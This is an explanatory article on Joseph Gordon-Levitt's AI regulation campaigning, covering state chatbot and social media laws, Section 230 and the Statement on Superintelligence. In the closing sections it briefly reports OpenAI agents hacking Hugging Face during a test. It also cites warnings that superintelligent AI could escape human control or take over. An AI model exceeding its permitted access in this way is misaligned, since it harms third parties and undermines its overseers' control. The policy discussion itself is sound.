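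According to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026), supporters of SB 1119 named it after Adam Raine, a California sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI. The law limits how long minors can spend with a chatbot and requires built-in mental health resources and a safety plan. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents, and a company that fails to act may face legal liability. Operators must also assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

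OpenAI supported the bill, saying that it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". That access is the main difference from AB 1064. California now regulates minors' use of chatbots much more strictly than it did under SB 243 alone, but a company does not have to show that its product is incapable of harm before a teenager may use it.

Another law in the package, which was harder on the industry, makes social media companies either remove "addictive" features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. Meta objected that personalised feeds are part of its products' value to teenagers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged a veto because it considered the bill effectively a ban on social media for under-16s. Newsom signed it even though the super PACs were still there and a presidential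 election was a year nearer. Gordon-Levitt had campaigned for this kind of rule, but in accounts of the package, the credit goes to the legislators and to families such as the Raines.

### Utah: HB 286 and the White House memo

In Utah, Gordon-Levitt chose a more modest bill and met a more powerful opponent. HB 286 was the work of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work for Google. It applied to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Deseret News (2026) lists their four duties:

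1. publish plans for public safety and for protecting children;
2. be honest about the risks of their models;
3. report safety incidents when they happen;
4. refrain from retaliating against employees who raise safety concerns.

The penalty would have been $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer would have had to publish its rules and follow them, but the bill did not restrict what a chatbot could tell a child. If the bill had applied to Meta in 2025, when the company's internal guidelines allowed "sensual" conversations with children, Meta would have had to publish a child-protection plan. It would then have had to disclose that guideline, change it or risk a penalty for misleading the public.

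Gordon-Levitt testified to a Utah House committee for about four minutes on 27 January 2026, during a trip to the Sundance film festival. He said that much of AI's impact would be "great", but that the companies developing it were "amoral" and guided only by making money. He also said there were more laws on making and selling a sandwich than on this technology. The comparison works as a complaint about priorities, but it was already out of date as a description of the law, because SB 243 had taken effect in California that month and Utah had required some disclosure of AI use since 2024.

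Two groups spoke against the bill, according to KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies*. TechNet called it "overly prescriptive and untested" and warned that it would make Utah an outlier. May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute, a Utah nonprofit that promotes new technology, objected that the bill did not define "severe emotional distress" in minors. She said children are not good at regulating their emotions, so companies would have to decide what the phrase meant. The criticism was fair, but an amendment could have addressed it. The committee voted unanimously to send the bill to the full House, though one member also wanted clearer definitions.

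On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a memo to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader in the Utah Senate. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), is one sentence long and gives no legal argument. In it, the office declares itself "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Axios' *Scoop* reports that White House officials had also urged Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks to drop the bill, without offering changes that would make it acceptable. President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws late in 2025. The order named only Colorado, so many people had expected the administration to target states run by Democrats.

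Days after the memo, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, Utah's term for putting it on hold. It never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. The memo seems to have been decisive, given its timing and the remarks of House Speaker Mike Schultz, who said he understood the administration's concerns, mentioned national security, and promised that the House would keep studying the bill. ParentsRISE!, a parents' online safety group, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders that HB 286 was "the bare minimum".

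Other Utah AI bills were still advancing, Cabrera (2026) reported on 26 February in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*. Fiefia's second bill, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, had passed the House and was headed to the Senate. It would require companies to remind minors every hour that they are not talking to a person, and would bar chatbots from producing sexual content for minors or promoting suicide, self-harm or illegal activity to them. The House had also passed a bill requiring large platforms to get a person's consent before generating an intimate image of them, and the Senate had passed one applying defamation law to AI-made content.

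The chatbot bill interfered with companies' products far more than HB 286 did, but Utah's Republican leaders found it easier to support because they distinguish between developing AI and using it on children. KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt shares fears about AI at Utah conference* quotes Governor Spencer Cox drawing this distinction in December. He said government should not regulate the development of AI, but once a company gives his child a sexualised chatbot, "it's my business". Fiefia insisted that HB 286 did not touch development either. But its duties fell on the companies that build the models, whatever the models were used for, and this brought it into conflict with Washington.

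### Washington: the bill to end Section 230

In February 2026, Gordon-Levitt spent a day in Washington to support a bill by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, that would set an expiration date for Section 230. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, had invited him.

Section 230 does not treat a website as the publisher of what someone else has written. If a man falsely posts on Facebook that his neighbour is a thief, the neighbour can sue the man for defamation but generally cannot sue Facebook. Section 230 would not protect the company if its own staff had written the accusation. The law also protects a site that removes posts in good faith.

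Gordon-Levitt published his speech in the Joe's Journal piece *Senators are people too*. He spoke first as a father, in a room where other parents had brought photographs of children harmed online, and said the harm might have been prevented if technology companies had known they could be sued. He argued that when Congress passed Section 230, sites that carried users' posts were "neutral platforms", rather like telephone carriers. Today, he said, a handful of giant companies use algorithms to promote whatever holds attention and brings in advertising, so the old protection no longer makes sense. He said ending it would not solve everything but was "the right first step", and he wanted the Senate to pass the bill 100 to 0.

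Mike Masnick, who founded the technology news site Techdirt, replied that Gordon-Levitt had the law backwards. Masnick is right about the history. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. A rival that did not moderate had escaped liability four years earlier. The two rulings gave sites a legal reason to leave everything up, and Congress wrote Section 230 to remove it. The law was meant for sites that make choices about content, and it has never required neutrality.

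Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, also opposed him, in an open letter. Defenders of Section 230 commonly argue that repeal would help the largest tech companies. Meta can pay lawyers to fight thousands of claims, while a small site may go out of business defending a case it would have won. HitRecord, which depended on strangers' uploads, is the kind of site that would be at risk.

This leaves open whether a company should answer for posts that its algorithm pushes at a child. Congress wrote Section 230 in 1996 with message boards in mind, and it could keep the protection for hosting a post while removing it for promoting one. Gordon-Levitt moved towards that position in his reply to the critics, saying that the law should be "upgraded, not eliminated". A sunset bill only sets a deadline, in the hope that Congress will agree on a replacement. If Congress fails, the protection disappears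 for HitRecord as well as for Meta. The bill itself will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in January 2027, and Durbin is retiring, so he will not be able to introduce it again. On 14 March Gordon-Levitt published a long conversation about Section 230 with Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Bloomberg journalist Olivia Carville.

He also overstated the protection Section 230 gives the companies when he said they "cannot be" sued under it. California and 28 other states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of deliberately designing features to addict children, and in 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle, the Associated Press reports. The states based their case on Meta's design choices rather than on users' posts.

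#### Whether the law covers chatbots

Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that "another" party provides. When a companion chatbot tells a child that it loves her, the company's model produces the sentence, not another user. That makes the company at least partly responsible for creating it, and Section 230 does not protect a party from liability for what it helps to create. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, when he said that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting other people's content, though his remark was not a ruling.

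A company could argue that its model only rearranges text that other people wrote, in response to a user's prompt. Its lawyers could cite Gordon-Levitt's own claim that the only intelligence in these models is human. The argument is weak when a chatbot writes an original reply and stronger when it quotes a web page. Some cases are mixed, such as when one user designs a character, another talks to it and the company's model writes the lines.

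If Section 230 doesn't cover a chatbot's original replies, as seems likely, repealing it would do little about the conversations that first brought Gordon-Levitt into this campaign. The Raines sued OpenAI, and a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, while Section 230 was in force. Repeal would matter far more for social media feeds. Laws such as SB 1119 apply more directly to companion chatbots because they specify what a company owes a child and what happens if it fails.

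### "The law should be shutting them down"

Days after Newsom signed the California package, Gordon-Levitt spoke at TIME's third annual dinner for the people on its list of influential figures in AI. He said that AI companies were operating "in such a way that the law should be shutting them down" (Dodds, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls on Government to Shut Down and Regulate AI Companies*). This wording criticizes how the companies behave and leaves open the possibility that they could change and stay in business.

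Even so, he was asking for much more than the measures he had supported before. AB 1064 would have kept some products away from minors, HB 286 would have fined a developer $1 million for a first violation, and the repeal of Section 230 would have exposed companies to more lawsuits. In January he had told Utah's legislators that "virtually no laws" governed AI. If that were true, no existing law could shut the companies down, so his remark about shutting them down makes most sense as a demand for new legislation.

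## Signing the Statement on Superintelligence

Gordon-Levitt signed a proposal to stop AI companies from building superintelligence eleven months before he told the TIME dinner that the law should be shutting those companies down. FLI released the proposal, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025, and *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) reported the launch for Fortune that morning. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now carries the date 27 March 2026.

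### What the Statement asks for

The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and want it to stay in place until there is:

1. "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control; and
2. "strong public buy-in".

In a short preamble to its *Statement on Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute welcomes AI tools that could bring health and prosperity, but objects to many leading companies' stated goal of building superintelligence within a decade. It lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction.

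A government that accepted the wording could not lift the prohibition until both conditions were met, but it could keep the prohibition afterwards.

The Statement doesn't name anyone to enforce the prohibition, which could be a job for national governments, a treaty body or both. The scope of the prohibition is also uncertain, because FLI has defined superintelligence in two ways. Under the preamble, a superintelligence outperforms everyone at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while under the press release it only has to do so at "most". A system that outdoes every mathematician, programmer and lawyer but cannot run a small company for a month might count as superintelligence under the press release but not under the preamble.

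It is also unclear which scientists would have to agree, or how many. If four in five AI researchers thought a design was safe but Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton did not, people could reasonably disagree about whether a broad consensus existed.

In a March 2023 letter, FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the laboratories did not pause. The Statement has no such threshold or timetable, and it concerns something nobody had yet built, whereas the 2023 letter would have interrupted work already under way.

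The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz refused to sign the 2023 letter but signed the Statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz (2025) reads the prohibition as covering only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. On that reading, companies could keep building ordinary AI.

### Who signed, and how many

The Statement made news largely because of who signed it. The scientists included Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the business figures included Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson. Steve Bannon, the strategist and Trump ally, signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the papal adviser on AI Paolo Benanti, two evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Daniel Kwan and Natasha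 Lyonne, who founded the Creators Coalition on AI with Gordon-Levitt two months later, also signed.

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* notes that FLI quoted warnings from chief executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei in support of the petition, though none of them had signed it. Musk had signed the 2023 letter.

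Nolan reported more than 1,000 signatories on the morning of the launch. FLI announced more than 15,000 that evening and almost 65,000 by the end of the month. Two later figures conflict. A saved copy of the Statement's page shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, whereas FLI's list of its open letters gives 134,015. The lower figure is close to the October total, so it probably dates from late 2025. The list also includes a declaration from 24 March 2026, so its figure is more recent and is the better one to use for 2026.

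### The poll and the "95%"

FLI released a poll with the Statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the sample to match the population, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples. They then read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

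The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73 percent of respondents supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, while 12 percent opposed strong regulation. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should wait until developers could show it was safe and controllable, or should never exist. Only 5 percent supported what the institute calls the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

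Max Tegmark, FLI's president, inverted the last figure, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The table breaks down that 95 percent. It combines the groups in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) with the split of the 64 percent given in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The two approximate figures come from subtraction.

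| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| In none of these groups | about 4% |

Tegmark's 95 percent included everyone except the 5 percent who answered "as quickly as possible". Nearly a third of that 95 percent had not asked for a halt, and about 11 percent of all adults were content with normal business processes. Normal business led Google, OpenAI and Meta to race each other, so that answer is arguably closer to the status quo than "as quickly as possible" is. A fair summary is that about two-thirds of Americans wanted superhuman AI delayed or stopped and about a sixth wanted it to go ahead.

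That is still a large majority, even though two-thirds of respondents thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build superhuman AI. The majority also seems to have lasted. In September 2026 Common Dreams reported a poll on a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence, which 63 percent of Republicans, 72 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of independents supported. Overall, 25 percent of respondents opposed it. If "strong public buy-in" means majority support, the United States is a long way from it.

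Almost half of the 64 percent wanted superhuman AI never to exist, even if scientists concluded it was safe, so the figure doesn't exactly measure support for the Statement.

### Gordon-Levitt's argument for signing

Gordon-Levitt explained his decision in a video on X and a shorter quotation in FLI's press release. Put together, they make an argument in four steps:

1. AI built for a specific purpose could help cure diseases or strengthen national security, and he wants both.
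2. Companies are instead building "one big product that does everything", because it will make more money.
3. That product will imitate a person, seduce children, hook adults on "slop", blur truth and falsehood, and so weaken democracy.
4. Superintelligence should therefore wait until "we can prove it's safe" and the public wants it.

A general-purpose tool might do the same good that specialised tools can. If a general-purpose model, still well short of superintelligence, helped researchers find a treatment for a disease, Gordon-Levitt could welcome the treatment and reply that the prohibition would not cover such a model. This is a good defence of the Statement, but it gives up part of his argument, because the Statement allows "one big product" as long as it stays below superintelligence.

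Profit is a large part of why companies build general products. Training a large model is expensive, and a company recovers the cost faster if it can sell the same model to programmers, doctors and lonely teenagers. There are also technical reasons, because a model that helps design a drug is more useful if it can also read papers, write code and handle statistics. A developer who cared only about cures might therefore build something broad. Gordon-Levitt's best reply is that none of this requires the model to act like a friend or a lover, and that companies add such behaviour because it sells.

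His case is weakest where it connects exploitation to superintelligence. The Meta chatbots behind his complaint about "synthetic intimacy" were nowhere near outperforming all humans, and the prohibition would not have changed what they wrote. He says exploitation is what the big companies "are talking about when they talk about building superintelligence". This is recognisably a criticism of Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence", but the Statement uses the word for something else. He could argue more strongly that a system more persuasive than any human could manipulate people far more effectively than today's chatbots do, and that the time to object is before it exists. That is a reason to fear superintelligence, but children using chatbots now would still depend on laws like those he has backed in the states.

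His conclusion also sets a stricter standard than the Statement, which requires scientific consensus. Gordon-Levitt asks for proof, and scientists can reach a consensus without it. On HitRecord, however, he described the petition as a call for superintelligence development to meet "basic safety standards", which sounds much milder than a prohibition.

Gordon-Levitt's arguments about tools, profit and exploitation would justify strict rules for chatbots and advertising. Halting superintelligence needs a further reason, which the scientists who signed with him provide.

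### The people or the machines

Bengio, Russell and Hinton all worry that an AI more intelligent than people could do harm that nobody intended. Bengio signed because he believes researchers must first work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through conflicting aims or misuse. Russell pointed out that the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. Hinton has warned since leaving Google in 2023 that AI could become more intelligent than people and take control from them.

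Gordon-Levitt worries more about AI's owners than about AI itself. In his October 2026 interview with the New York Times, he said that people shouldn't be scared of an AI but should be "concerned about the people building AI", as Ray reports. Asked what worried him most, he objected that reducing the subject to "one sound bite of fear" was part of the problem. He then named the decline of democracy and empathy, and companies betting that they will "take over the entire economy". He said such a takeover would be totalitarianism, according to The A.V. Club. Tom's Guide's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt warns the real AI threat isn't killer robots* presents the interview as a warning about who gets to control AI.

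These fears lead to different remedies. If a company with no advertising and admirable managers were about to build superintelligence, much of Gordon-Levitt's objection would disappear, but Russell would still ask whether anyone could control the system. If the company had solved the control problem completely and answered to nobody, it would have answered Russell's main question. Gordon-Levitt's fear of a few firms running the economy would be closer to coming true, however, because the system would do exactly what its owners wanted. The Statement's condition about scientific consensus addresses the first case and its condition about public buy-in addresses the second, which helps explain how people with such different concerns could sign the same sentence.

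The contrast is only partial. Bengio also wants the public to have a much stronger say, and Gordon-Levitt directs people to Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of machines more capable than their makers. But his October remark makes an unnecessary choice between two concerns. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) describes the incident as a warning sign. Anyone worried about people's decision to run that test also has reason to worry about what the agents did during it.

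### Critics and replies

Much of the press coverage began with the famous names. Fortune's headline opened with Prince Harry. Transformer, an AI publication whose publisher receives money from FLI, put Meghan first. Gordon-Levitt usually appeared in the lists of names. Nolan briefly described him as an actor who had recently raised concerns about Meta.

Reactions to his own decision to sign are few, and most come from readers of his HitRecord post. Several thanked him. One thought companies' motives were a better target than the idea of making intelligent things, which is close to what Gordon-Levitt said a year later. Another insisted that superintelligence was impossible because computers have no desires. A third wrote that the petition would do nothing about China or Russia and called it "the nuclear bomb all over again".

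The Statement drew more developed criticism. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, complained on X that it didn't explain how a moratorium would work and that one would be very hard to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Mowshowitz added that the loudest opponents didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own reckoning the prohibition would sacrifice almost nothing in the meantime. That addresses concerns about what a ban would sacrifice, but not Ball's concern about enforcement, and it becomes less reassuring as companies get closer to superintelligence.

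Alexander has since proved partly right, because people did produce details. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, published in September 2026, FLI's chief executive asked every country to require licences before development and again before release, to hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI (Aguirre, 2026). Countries would also bar companies that could not meet basic safety requirements from their markets.

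The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

But the bill also shows how hard it is to define superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", without specifying whether the human is an average person or the best expert. If it is an average person, the definition may cover chatbots on sale today, whereas the Statement's definition would cover none of them. The bill's ban is also permanent, with no provision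 for consensus or buy-in to end it, so someone could sign the Statement and oppose the bill without contradiction.

The objection about rival countries applies to both. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders responded by citing the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. That treaty shows that rivals can make such agreements, but an agreement on AI would be much harder to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell from outside a data centre what kind of model a company is training there. The Statement doesn't limit the prohibition to one country, so it doesn't propose that the United States stop alone, but it also offers no way of getting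 China to stop.

Russell wrote in the press release that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since regulators keep a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, and that isn't usually called a ban. But a drug company knows which trials it has to run, and the Statement doesn't specify which tests an AI developer would have to pass. Until someone does, the prohibition would be a ban in practice for developers. FLI also weakened Russell's case by calling it a ban. Tegmark said in the same press release that experts "want to ban it", and FLI's newsletter had "ban" in its headline.

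### No government or company has adopted it

By December 2026 no government had enacted the prohibition and no frontier developer had accepted it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes his bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the subject, praised the bill's sponsors but declined to endorse the bill and asked for "a more measured approach".

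Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links the American bill to a British one by the MP Alex Sobel. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

At the United Nations in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The Statement's signatories share this principle, but the declaration doesn't prohibit anything. The United States rejected even the softer proposals. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or build new global institutions. A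 day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, a usage under which a prohibition on superintelligence would cover every chatbot in the country.

The companies' own pledges are weaker. Sanders's office cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models become too powerful for their safeguards, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Each company decides for itself when its models have reached that point, so the pledges don't require scientific consensus or public consent. Altman and Amodei both asked the Security Council for international safeguards and have called for slower development while continuing to build more powerful models. Two industry employees, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante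 Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, have gone further by publicly endorsing the Sanders and Casar bill.
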